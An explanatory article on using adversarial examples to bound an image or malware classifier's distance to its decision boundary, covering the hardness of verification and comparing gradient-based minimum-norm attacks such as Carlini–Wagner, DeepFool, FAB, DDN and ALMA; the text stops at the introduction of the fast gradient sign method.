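# Searching for adversarial examples to bound a classifier's distance to its decision boundary

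## What one adversarial example proves about the distance to the boundary

A classifier is a function that assigns every input one label from a fixed list. It may label photographs by the animal in them, or PDF files as harmless or malicious. The labels divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and the surfaces where regions meet are the decision boundary. An adversarial example lies close to a given input but across that boundary, so the classifier labels the two differently. With images, the difference between the two inputs is often too small for a person to notice.

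Adversarial examples are useful for testing classifiers as well as attacking them, because each one gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. That distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the input's label, and for a large neural network nobody can read it directly from the weights. If a change of size 0.3 alters the label, the boundary is at most 0.3 away.

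Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, attacked neural networks and support vector machines (an older type of classifier) on handwritten digits and on malware hidden in PDF files. They fixed a maximum distance beforehand and, within it, followed the gradient towards the input with the lowest "malicious" score. They wanted a confident error because a defender can undo a marginal one by slightly changing the decision threshold. An example found this way tends to lie well past the boundary, so its distance from the original input gives only a loose upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

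In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" and posed the problem of finding the smallest change to an image that gives it a chosen other label. Minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that alters the label, are still in use, as are fixed-radius attacks, which search for any label change within a radius chosen beforehand.

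### Logits and the margin

A neural network classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class and assigns the label with the largest logit. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities, but this preserves their order, so the label stays the same. When classes tie for the largest logit, *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) chooses the one with the lowest number, and the calculations below do the same.

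The margin is the logit of the original class minus the largest of the other logits. The label stays the same while the margin is positive and changes when it is negative. At exactly zero, the label depends on the tie rule. Margin and distance have different units, so a large margin does not imply a large distance to the boundary. Multiplying every logit by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but it changes no labels and does not move the boundary.

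### The size of a change, and which changes count

Write x for the original input and x′ for the changed one. The perturbation is the difference x′ − x, a list of numbers with one entry per coordinate (for a grey image, one per pixel). Four ways of measuring its size are common. Take the perturbation (0.3, −0.4):

| Measure | Usual symbol | Size of (0.3, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed coordinates | L0 | 2 |
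| Sum of the absolute changes | L1 | 0.7 |
| Euclidean length | L2 | 0.5 |
| Largest single change | L∞ | 0.4 |

Mathematicians call such measures norms, although L0 is not strictly a norm because doubling a perturbation does not double the number of coordinates it changes. A distance to the boundary is meaningful only for a specified norm, because a limit on the largest change lets every pixel shift slightly, while a limit on the number of changed coordinates lets a few pixels turn from black to white.

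It also depends on which inputs are allowed. Szegedy and colleagues scaled pixel intensities to lie between 0 and 1 and accepted no image outside that range. In the PDF task of Biggio and colleagues, an attacker could not feasibly remove content from a file, only add to it. Call the set of allowed inputs X and the classifier f. The boundary distance of x is then

d(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : x′ in X and f(x′) ≠ f(x) },

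where ‖·‖ is the chosen norm and "inf", the infimum, is the largest number that none of the listed sizes falls below. If no allowed input has a different label, the set is empty and d(x) is infinite by convention.

The definition above uses the label the classifier gives to x, as does *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses the true label instead, so a misclassified input is at distance zero. The two definitions agree for correctly classified inputs.

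### The upper bound

Suppose that somebody produces an allowed input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x). The bound takes two lines:

1. The number ‖x′ − x‖ belongs to the set of sizes in the definition of d(x).
2. An infimum never exceeds a member of its set, so d(x) ≤ ‖x′ − x‖.

An input x′ that the model classifies differently from x is a witness that the distance from x to the decision boundary is at most the distance from x to x′. Checking a witness requires only running the model on both inputs and measuring the distance between them. The proof holds whether x′ came from careful optimisation, random guessing, or an attack on another network. A poor search gives a loose but valid bound. If there are several witnesses for the same x, the smallest bound replaces the others, so further searching can lower the bound but cannot raise it. One witness gives a bound in every norm, though the best witness in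 one norm may not be the best in another.

A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how loose a bound can be. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three classes, with logits

A = 0, B = x1 − 2, C = 4·x2 − 4.

The starting point is the origin, every point of the plane is allowed, and A wins ties.

| Class | Logit at the origin | Beats A when | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – | – |
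| B | −2 | x1 > 2 | 2 |
| C | −4 | x2 > 1 | 1 |

The label at the origin is A, with a margin of 2 over the runner-up, B, but the nearest class is C. C's logit starts 4 below A's and rises by 4 for each unit of movement, while B's rises by only 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general rule for linear classifiers, which is to divide each logit gap by the steepest rate at which movement closes it and take the smallest quotient. The quotients here are 2/1 = 2 for B and 4/4 = 1 for C, so d = 1. In this example, the distances are the same in L1, L2 and L∞ because each boundary involves a single coordinate.

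The witness (3, 3) has label C and proves that d ≤ 4.25 in the Euclidean norm, or d ≤ 3 in L∞. The witness (2.5, 0) has label B and proves that d ≤ 2.5. A search that targets only the runner-up can lower this bound towards 2 and no further, which is still valid but twice the true distance.

The example also shows why the distance is defined as an infimum. At (0, 1) the logits of A and C are equal and the label is still A, but the label changes at every height above 1. No witness therefore lies at exactly the boundary distance, though (0, 1.01) comes within a hundredth of it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had the same problem with their algorithm, which often converges to a point on the boundary, so they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. Applied to (0, 1), this gives the witness (0, 1.02) and the bound 1.02.

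The boundary distance depends on the allowed domain. If x2 may not exceed 0.5, no allowed point has label C and the distance rises to 2. The point (0, 1.02) still has a different label from the origin, but it is no longer a witness because it lies outside the domain.

### A search that finds nothing

Suppose a search starts at the origin, tries a thousand points along the x1 axis out to 1.9, and finds label A at all of them. The true value of d is 1, because the nearest boundary point lies in a direction the search didn't try, so the result doesn't show that d ≥ 1.9. It doesn't give an upper bound either, because there is no x′ to put into the inequality.

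The same holds for any finite list of trials on a continuous domain. If all the inputs tried have the original label, the boundary may still run between them, arbitrarily close to x, or the classifier may give every input that label. Distinguishing these cases requires further knowledge of the function, such as its weights.

Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused an error rate of 0%, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the adversarial size, fooled the network on only 5% of the images. A tester who relied on noise would have thought the boundary was far away, although every image had an adversarial example nearby. Szegedy and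 colleagues describe these examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely hits.

Searches that follow a gradient fail in other ways. Biggio and colleagues point out that the descent can settle in a local minimum where the classifier still gives the original label. Some models also have gradients that are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist, which is called gradient masking. Establishing a lower bound on d(x) therefore requires a proof about the network rather than a list of failed attacks.

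### Finding one and ruling all out

Behind this difference lies a difference in logic. Fix a radius r. Exactly one of these two statements is true:

- There exists an allowed x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r and f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- For all allowed x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x).

If the "there exists" statement is true, then d(x) ≤ r, and a single adversarial example proves it. If the "for all" statement is true, then d(x) ≥ r, but proving it requires accounting for every input in the ball. For example, suppose a greyscale image has 784 pixels with 256 possible levels, none of them fully black or white, and each pixel can change by at most one level. The ball then contains 3 to the power 784 images, about 10 to the power 374, which is too many to check one at a time.

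A method that could always decide whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius could also be used to compute the distance d(x). As Tjeng and colleagues note, one can test some radius, then half or double it, and keep narrowing the range. So the difficulty of the yes-or-no question carries over to computing d(x).

In complexity theory, the class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some power of the question's size. The class coNP contains those for which every "no" has such a certificate. A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for it would yield fast methods for everything else in NP. Most theorists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete questions. coNP-completeness is defined the same way for coNP.

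The results concern ReLU networks, which combine weighted sums with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to such a network satisfies given linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved a special case: it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given L∞ radius, for inputs stored with a fixed number of bits (Theorem 3.1). A corollary covers L1 and L2. Deciding whether the radius contains no adversarial example is therefore coNP-complete. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several related robustness questions are also coNP-complete.

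Membership in NP is the easy half, since the certificate is the witness. The hard half is a translation from 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses together. Marro and Lombardi turn a formula into a classifier as follows:

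1. Every variable becomes one input coordinate. A value above ½ stands for true, and a value of ½ or less for false.
2. The original input is (½, …, ½) and the radius is ½ in L∞, so the ball is the whole cube of points with coordinates between 0 and 1. Each assignment has a point in it.
3. ReLUs convert the coordinates to exact zeros and ones and then evaluate the formula.
4. The network outputs class 0 at the centre in every case. Everywhere else it outputs class 1 if the formula is true there and class 0 if it is false.

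An adversarial example therefore exists within the radius exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Katz and colleagues compute each clause as 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which is 1 if at least one of the three literals q is 1 and 0 if all of them are 0; negation is 1 − q. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) gives the example (X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3). At the input (0, 1, 1, 0), the three clauses have literal sums of 2, 2 and 1, so each clause equals 1 and the label changes. Anyone with a fast and infallible search for adversarial examples could solve any 3SAT problem by building the network and attacking it.

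Sälzer and Lange corrected two flaws in the original proof by Katz and colleagues, and the theorem still holds. The original proof used an input as the certificate without showing that it can always be written down briefly, and real numbers can need infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess, for every ReLU, whether it is on (passing its value through) or off (returning zero). With this pattern fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming finds a suitable input of bounded length in polynomial time. The second flaw was in the component meant to keep inputs near 0 or 1, which also let through every value in between.

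The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2 to the power n on-off patterns, and the problem is solvable in polynomial time if n stays below a fixed limit. Few other restrictions help, and Sälzer and Lange show that the general problem, with linear conditions on inputs and outputs, remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The reduction from 3SAT uses one input coordinate for each variable, and *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* argues that it therefore leaves open the case where the number of inputs is fixed and only the network grows. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) is relevant to that case because its reduction encodes a whole assignment in the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and proves NP-hardness for inputs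 of that form.

### What the worst case leaves out

All these theorems concern the hardest networks of a given size, which the proofs construct by hand. A network built to encode a logic puzzle may not resemble one trained to recognise digits. Marro and Lombardi say they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice. They add that average-case results would need assumptions about the training data and are very hard to obtain.

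In practice, trained networks have been easier to check than the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues got exact answers for some networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, because within a small ball a large share of the units are always on or always off and so don't add to the number of patterns. This success depends on the network and the radius, and a larger ball leaves more units undecided.

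NP-completeness does not protect a model. Unless P = NP, no fast method can find an adversarial example within a given distance on every network that has one, but fast methods could still succeed nearly always on the networks people train. Szegedy and colleagues called the exact minimum distance hard to compute and settled for an approximation, yet they found a close adversarial example for every image they tried on every network they studied.

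## Using gradients to find the nearest label change

A minimum-norm attack can't get a search direction from the label alone, because the label stays constant until it jumps at the decision boundary. The logits vary continuously, so the attacks below follow gradients instead. A gradient lists how fast a score changes with each input coordinate. One forward pass computes all the logits, and one backward pass computes the gradient of a single score calculated from them.

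Larger perturbations change the label more easily but give looser bounds on the distance to the decision boundary. The attacks differ mainly in how they balance changing the label against keeping the perturbation small. None of them is guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that changes a neural network's label.

### Penalising the old label

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the condition that the label must change into a penalty. For an attack that accepts any new label, the quantity to minimise is

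‖δ‖² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0),

where δ is the perturbation, ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length, m is the margin and c is a positive constant. The second term is positive while the original class leads and zero once another class has caught up. Carlini and Wagner themselves aimed at one chosen class at a time, so their penalty is the amount by which the largest other logit exceeds the target's. Running every target and keeping the closest result gives an attack on the label in general.

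They compared seven penalty terms and found a factor of three between the best and the worst. The logit difference above did best, and cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of a class's probability, did worst, although earlier work had mostly used it. Cross-entropy did badly because the target's probability is almost flat near the original image, with an average gradient of about 2 to the power −20, while at the closest adversarial example the gradient is about one half. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary. Logits change almost linearly, so one value of c can work throughout the search.

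Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write the changed image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise over w, which can take any value. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives valid pixels. Clipping the image inside the objective would also keep pixels in range, but a coordinate can get stuck far outside the range because its gradient there is zero.

The constant c needed to reach the boundary depends on the target class. In the three-class example from the previous section, the logits are A = 0, B = x1 − 2 and C = 4·x2 − 4. Moving a length t from the origin towards B, along x1, gives the objective t² + c(2 − t) up to the boundary at t = 2. Its minimum is at t = c/2, so the search stops short of the boundary if c is below 4. Towards C, along x2, the objective is t² + c(4 − 4t), with its minimum at t = 2c, so c = 1/2 is enough to reach the boundary at t = 1. Above these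 values of c, the minimum stays on the boundary, where the logits tie and the classifier still outputs A. Replacing the 0 in the penalty with a small negative number, −κ, moves the minimum across the boundary.

Without a target, descent reaches B's boundary, although C's is closer. B is the runner-up at the origin, so the margin there is 2 − x1 and its gradient has no x2 component. Descent therefore moves along the x1 axis, where C's logit stays at −4, and returns a bound of 2 instead of 1. For c above about 0.54, the objective's lowest value is at C's boundary, so the error comes from the search, which never reaches that point.

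The same thing happens on real networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared this attack with exact minima on a very small digit classifier. In the worst cases, the attack's first steps led away from the nearest adversarial example, and it ended in a worse local minimum. A small initial step in the right direction fixed this, but random steps did not help much. Carlini and Wagner had proposed starting from random points in a ball whose radius is the smallest adversarial distance found so far. In the three-class example, a random start succeeds if it lands where C is already the runner-up, as at (0, 0.8).

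Carlini and Wagner recommend using the smallest c that changes the label. In their tests, the result was within 5% of that from the best c on 70% of inputs, and within 30% on 98%. They find this value with 20 rounds of binary search, each running up to 10,000 optimisation steps, for a maximum of 200,000 steps per image and target. The pseudo-code in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library, keeps the closest adversarial example found across all values of c, so a poor final value wastes time but doesn't loosen the bound.

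A tester can't avoid the search by fixing c in advance. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best c for individual MNIST digits varied from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,000-fold range. Models trained with adversarial examples often needed larger values. The attack is a reasonable choice when computing time matters little and the tester wants an independent check on faster methods.

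### Treating the boundary as flat

For two classes and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the label changes where f crosses zero. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, which is at most ‖w‖·‖r‖ in size, so bringing the score to zero takes a perturbation of length at least |f(x)|/‖w‖. The perturbation −f(x)·w/‖w‖² has this length and moves x to the boundary at a right angle, so the distance from x to the boundary is exactly |f(x)|/‖w‖.

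In other norms the same argument works with a different divisor, the dual norm of w. For changes measured in L∞, the divisor is the L1 norm of w, and the other way round; L2 is its own dual. Take w = (3, 4) and a score of 10:

| Norm of the perturbation | Divisor | Distance | Decrease in each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | 2 | 1.2 and 1.6 |
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1.43 | 1.43 and 1.43 |
| L1 | larger of 3 and 4 = 4 | 2.5 | 0 and 2.5 |

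An L∞ attack changes every coordinate by the same amount, because changing the less useful ones too doesn't increase the L∞ distance, whereas an L1 attack changes only the most effective coordinate.

DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies this formula to a network again and again:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current point.
2. For every other class, divide its logit gap to the original class by the dual norm of the difference between the two gradients.
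3. Step to the flat boundary of the class with the smallest quotient.
4. Repeat from the new point until the label changes.

At the origin of the three-class example, DeepFool estimates a distance of 2/1 = 2 to B and 4/4 = 1 to C. It therefore chooses C, the class that descent on the margin missed. Ignoring the small overshoot, it steps to (0, 1) and returns a distance of 1.

DeepFool has two weaknesses because a network is only approximately linear near any point. It measures each step from the current point, not from the original input, so after several steps the total perturbation can point in a poor direction. It also stops at the first label change, even if another is closer to the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. Its perturbations can be much larger than necessary on adversarially trained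 models. On one such MNIST network, Rony and colleagues measured a mean perturbation of 4.96 for DeepFool, against 1.84 for their own attack. DeepFool is fast, often needing only a few iterations, so it suits a first rough bound on many inputs.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) biases each step towards the original input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, linearise the network as DeepFool does, but project both the current point and the original input onto the resulting flat boundary. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections. The weight on the original input's projection is the current point's distance to the flat boundary divided by the sum of the two points' distances, up to a fixed cap.

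Suppose a search from the origin has drifted to (0.5, 0.9). DeepFool would step straight up to (0.5, 1), at distance 1.12 from the origin. FAB also projects the origin itself onto the boundary, which gives (0, 1). The current point is 0.1 from the boundary and the origin is 1 from it, so the origin's projection gets a weight of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and the next point is about (0.45, 1). Repeating this step brings the search towards (0, 1). FAB also steps slightly past the boundary so that the label changes. After a success, it shrinks the perturbation to 90% of its size and continues from there. At the end, it uses three forward passes to find a closer crossing along the line back to the original.

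FAB works in L1, L2 and L∞ and has no step size to tune. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its result. Its projections account exactly for the limits on pixel values, whereas DeepFool may go outside them. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration. With many classes, an iteration can take more computation because comparing the classes requires a gradient for each. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) lists 10,000 gradients for 1,000 iterations on a ten-class digit task.

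FAB can still get stuck at the edge of the domain. If x2 cannot exceed 0.5 in the three-class example, C cannot be reached and the true distance is 2. FAB's rule for choosing a class doesn't account for the limit, so FAB still chooses C, moves to the nearest allowed point, (0, 0.5), and stays there because it chooses C again. A run that targets B finds the boundary immediately. FAB is a good choice for L1 or L∞ bounds when the model's logits have an unusual scale, though it is preferable to run it with several target classes.

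### Checking the angle at the boundary

The flat case suggests a test for any Euclidean result. If the nearest boundary point lies strictly inside the allowed domain and the boundary is smooth there, the perturbation must be perpendicular to the boundary at that point. If the perturbation had a component along the boundary, moving the point slightly in the opposite direction along the boundary would bring it closer to x.

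Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measure how close a perturbation is to perpendicular to the decision boundary. They shorten or lengthen the perturbation until it ends on the boundary, compute the gradient of the difference between the two competing logits there, and take the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and that gradient. A cosine of 1 means the two are parallel, so the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, DeepFool's perturbations had a cosine of 0.89 for a simple network but only 0.14 and 0.21 for two larger ones. Many were also longer than necessary. A minimal perturbation should stop changing the label when shrunk slightly, but DeepFool's typically still changed it when shrunk to about 90% of their length.

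SuperDeepFool repairs the direction with one extra step. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the normal n at that point, and replaces the perturbation r by its component along n:

r ← (r·n / ‖n‖²) · n.

If the new point has the original label, the two stages repeat. In the drifted example, DeepFool ends at (0.5, 1), where the cosine of the angle between r and C's normal, (0, 4), is 0.89. A single projection gives (4/16)·(0, 4) = (0, 1), the nearest boundary point. On a CIFAR-10 network, the projection reduced the median perturbation from 0.15 to 0.10 but increased the number of gradients computed from 14 to 32. Projecting three times in a row gave worse results than projecting once, perhaps because each projection shortens the perturbation and can undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

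A perturbation can pass the test without being minimal. In the three-class example, the perturbation (2, 0) is parallel to B's normal, with a cosine of 1, but its length is twice the true distance. If the region with the original label is a disc and x lies off-centre, both the nearest and farthest boundary points pass.

A cosine below 1 between the perturbation and the boundary's normal doesn't always mean that a shorter perturbation exists. For example, if the boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 1.5, the search starts at the origin and x1 can't exceed 0.5, then the nearest allowed boundary point is (0.5, 1), where the cosine is about 0.95. Such limits also affect images with many fully black or white pixels, which start on the edge of their domain. ReLU networks add another exception because their boundaries consist of flat pieces. Where two pieces form a corner pointing towards x, the corner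 can be the nearest point, and it has no single normal. Away from corners and domain edges, a low cosine is an easily computed sign that more searching will help.

### Shrinking the radius after success

An attack can also do without a penalty by fixing a radius, searching for a label change on that sphere and adjusting the radius as it goes. Rony and colleagues call their version Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). Each iteration does the following:

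1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy of the original class and scale it to a chosen step length.
2. Add it to the perturbation.
3. If the current point has a new label, multiply the radius by 1 − γ; otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
4. Rescale the perturbation to the new radius and clip the pixels to the allowed range.

The search starts at radius 1 with γ set to 0.05. A hundred consecutive reductions bring the radius below 0.006, roughly the size of the smallest possible change to an image with 256 levels per pixel. Near the boundary, successes and failures alternate, and each pair multiplies the radius by 1 − γ², reducing it by 0.25%. The search therefore becomes finer without a binary search over a constant.

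On MNIST, DDN used 100 gradients per image and came within 5% of the mean perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack reached with 54,007. On ImageNet, a set of large photographs in 1,000 classes, DDN's perturbations were smaller on average (0.38 against 0.47). DDN attacked 1,000 images in under ten minutes, while Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours, but DDN missed 0.4% of the images until it was given 300 iterations.

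DDN uses cross-entropy, which did badly as a penalty, but it keeps only the gradient's direction. That direction still depends on the scale of the logits. At the origin of the three-class example, the cross-entropy gradient is about (0.12, 0.06). C contributes to the gradient from the start, and C's share grows as the search moves up. With steps of length 1, DDN crosses into C at the fourth iteration, at a radius of 1.22, and the radius can then shrink towards 1. Multiplying every logit by ten moves no boundary, but it makes C's probability at the origin negligible next to B's. The gradient then points along x1, and DDN moves towards B and a bound of 2.

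The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to L0, L1 and L∞. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, follow the margin instead of cross-entropy and update the radius ε by three rules:

- Before the first success, ε becomes the current perturbation's size plus the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. This is the flat-boundary estimate again.
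- After a success, ε shrinks by a factor 1 − γ and never exceeds the best distance so far.
- After a failure that follows an earlier success, ε grows by a factor 1 + γ.

FMN shrinks γ during the run, which damps the swings around the boundary. It also lets the perturbation lie anywhere inside the radius, whereas DDN always stretches it to the full radius. Pintor and colleagues found that this stretching hinders the search in other norms, especially those that favour few changes.

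Each iteration of DDN or FMN takes one forward and one backward pass. Both attacks end at a local minimum, and FMN starts towards B in the three-class example because it follows the margin. FMN can also start from an input that already has another label, which may lead it to a different part of the boundary. It then begins with a ten-step binary search along the line between that input and x. The number of iterations matters on difficult models. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that FMN's success rate fell from 89% to 68% when they cut its iterations from 1,000 to 100. DDN is useful for quick Euclidean bounds, and FMN for getting bounds in several norms with one simple method.

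### Adjusting the penalty during the search

The Carlini–Wagner attack wastes most of its computation on full runs with the wrong value of the constant c. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) introduces ALMA, the Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks, which uses optimisation theory to correct the constant within a single run.

An augmented Lagrangian method replaces c · max(m, 0) with a smooth penalty that has an adjustable multiplier μ and curvature ρ. A standard choice of penalty has slope max(0, μ + ρm), and the method sets μ to this slope after each round. The multiplier grows while the classifier still assigns the original label and falls once the margin m is negative.

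The move towards B in the three-class example shows where μ ends up. The quantity to minimise is t² plus the penalty on the margin 2 − t. With μ = 1 and ρ = 2, setting the derivative to zero gives 2t = 1 + 2(2 − t), so t = 1.25. The new multiplier is the slope there, 2.5. The next rounds give:

| Round | t | New μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.625 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 1.8125 | 3.625 |

The distance tends to 2 and μ tends to 4, which is the constant that the penalty method had to find by trial. For C, μ would tend to 1/2.

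The textbook method nearly solves each round before it updates the multiplier μ, which is too slow for an attack with a few hundred steps. ALMA updates the perturbation and μ together at every step. This makes μ jump, so ALMA smooths it by adding 90% of the old value to 10% of the new one. On one MNIST digit, smoothing reduced the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA increases ρ if the attack has found no label change and the margin has stopped improving. It also divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the result.

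ALMA works with any differentiable distance. Rony, Granger and colleagues ran it with L1, L2, a formula for visible colour difference and a perceptual distance computed by another network. This flexibility is the main reason to choose it over DDN or FAB, whose projections depend on the norm. ALMA can get stuck in a local minimum, and it needs enough steps for μ to adapt. On the provably trained MNIST network above, reducing its steps from 1,000 to 100 made the median perturbation four times larger.

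*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes the same balance as a game between two players. One player changes δ to reduce the weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for keeping the old label. The other changes the weight λ to increase that sum, so the penalty becomes heavier while the label is unchanged. Both players move at every step, so the weight can change before a run finishes. The penalty is log(1 + e^m), which has a gradient everywhere, unlike the margin cut off at zero. The plain version for the Euclidean norm is called primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD).

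The other norms have kinks or jumps where ordinary gradients fail. PDPGD handles these with a "proximal" step, the second P in its name. After following the gradient of the label penalty, the attack shrinks the perturbation by a rule that depends on the norm. For L1, the rule subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each coordinate and sets coordinates smaller than that amount to zero. With an amount of 0.1, (0.5, −0.05) becomes (0.4, 0). PDPGD covers L0, L1, L2 and L∞, uses one forward and one backward pass per step, and can start from any point. It suits norms with kinks and budgets that allow many restarts, which help because each run reaches only a local minimum.

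### Changing as few coordinates as possible

L0 is the hardest of the four measures to minimize with gradients, because the number of changed coordinates stays the same while one of them moves from 0.1 to 0.9. Carlini and Wagner worked around this by running their Euclidean attack, freezing the pixels that had little effect on the output, and repeating the attack on the rest. Each round is a full attack, which takes a lot of computation, and later rounds can't change a pixel that was frozen too early.

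Sigma-zero replaces the count of changed coordinates with a smooth sum, in which each coordinate contributes δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) for a small constant σ. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the sum is close to the true count but has a gradient. After each step, the attack sets every coordinate below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold when the label has changed, which removes more coordinates, and lowers it when the label has not. DDN makes the same kind of correction to the radius instead of the number of coordinates. The search can still settle on a poor set of coordinates, so restarts matter. Sigma-zero handles only L0, where it is the attack to try first.

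### Which attacks lead

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared Euclidean attacks on two ImageNet networks with the same architecture, one trained normally and one adversarially. Lower medians are better.

| Attack | Median, normal training | Gradients | Median, adversarial training | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |
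| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.21 | 82,667 | 1.17 | 52,000 |

SuperDeepFool finds only slightly smaller distances than ALMA, FAB and FMN, and its inventors ran that comparison. Its advantage in computation is much clearer. The ranking also changes with the model. On the provably trained MNIST network, ALMA reached a median distance of 1.26 with 1,000 gradients, while SuperDeepFool reached 1.37 with 52. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed fewer than 5% of the labels there even after 90,000 gradients, so more computation doesn't make up for a search that suits the model badly.

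The broadest recent evidence comes from Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, who ran seven attacks on 30 robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. They let a greedy procedure divide 12,000 queries per input among the attacks, each time choosing the addition that improved the combined result most per query. One of the seven is their own minimum-norm version of APGD, originally a fixed-radius attack. The procedure chose this division, where a dash means that the attack does not cover the norm:

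| Norm | APGD version | PDPGD or PDGD | ALMA | FMN | DDN | Sigma-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | – | 3,200 | – | 300 | – | 8,500 |
| L1 | 9,000 | 2,700 | 0 | 300 | – | – |
| L2 | 2,900 | 6,100 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | – |
| L∞ | 7,500 | 3,500 | – | 1,000 | – | – |

Sigma-zero leads when distance is the number of changed coordinates, the APGD version leads for L1 and L∞, and PDGD leads for L2, with ALMA second. The numbers measure what an attack adds to the others, so DDN's zero means that it found little that the rest had missed, and its bounds may still have been good. FMN's small shares have a similar explanation, as Scionis and colleagues note that some attacks rarely improve after their first 100 or 200 queries.

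PDGD used 5,100 of its 6,100 queries on restarts and on runs aimed at particular classes. This fits the three-class example, where descent from the origin misses C but a run aimed at C finds it immediately. A tester with extra queries should therefore vary the start and the target before lengthening a single run.

Scionis and colleagues did not evaluate DeepFool, SuperDeepFool, FAB or the Carlini–Wagner attack, so their results don't show whether PDGD or SuperDeepFool gives the tighter Euclidean bound. PDGD and SuperDeepFool still work well in sequence. SuperDeepFool finds a good bound using a few dozen gradients, and running PDGD and ALMA against several target classes may then lower it.

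## Searching within a fixed radius and turning the result into a distance

A fixed-radius attack uses all its steps to search for a label change within radius ε of x, without minimizing the perturbation. It needs no penalty constant, and the most common robustness tests work this way, but getting a tight bound on the distance requires further searching.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

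*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes a single gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

Here L is the loss that the attack is meant to increase, usually the cross-entropy of the original class. The sign function replaces each coordinate of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0.

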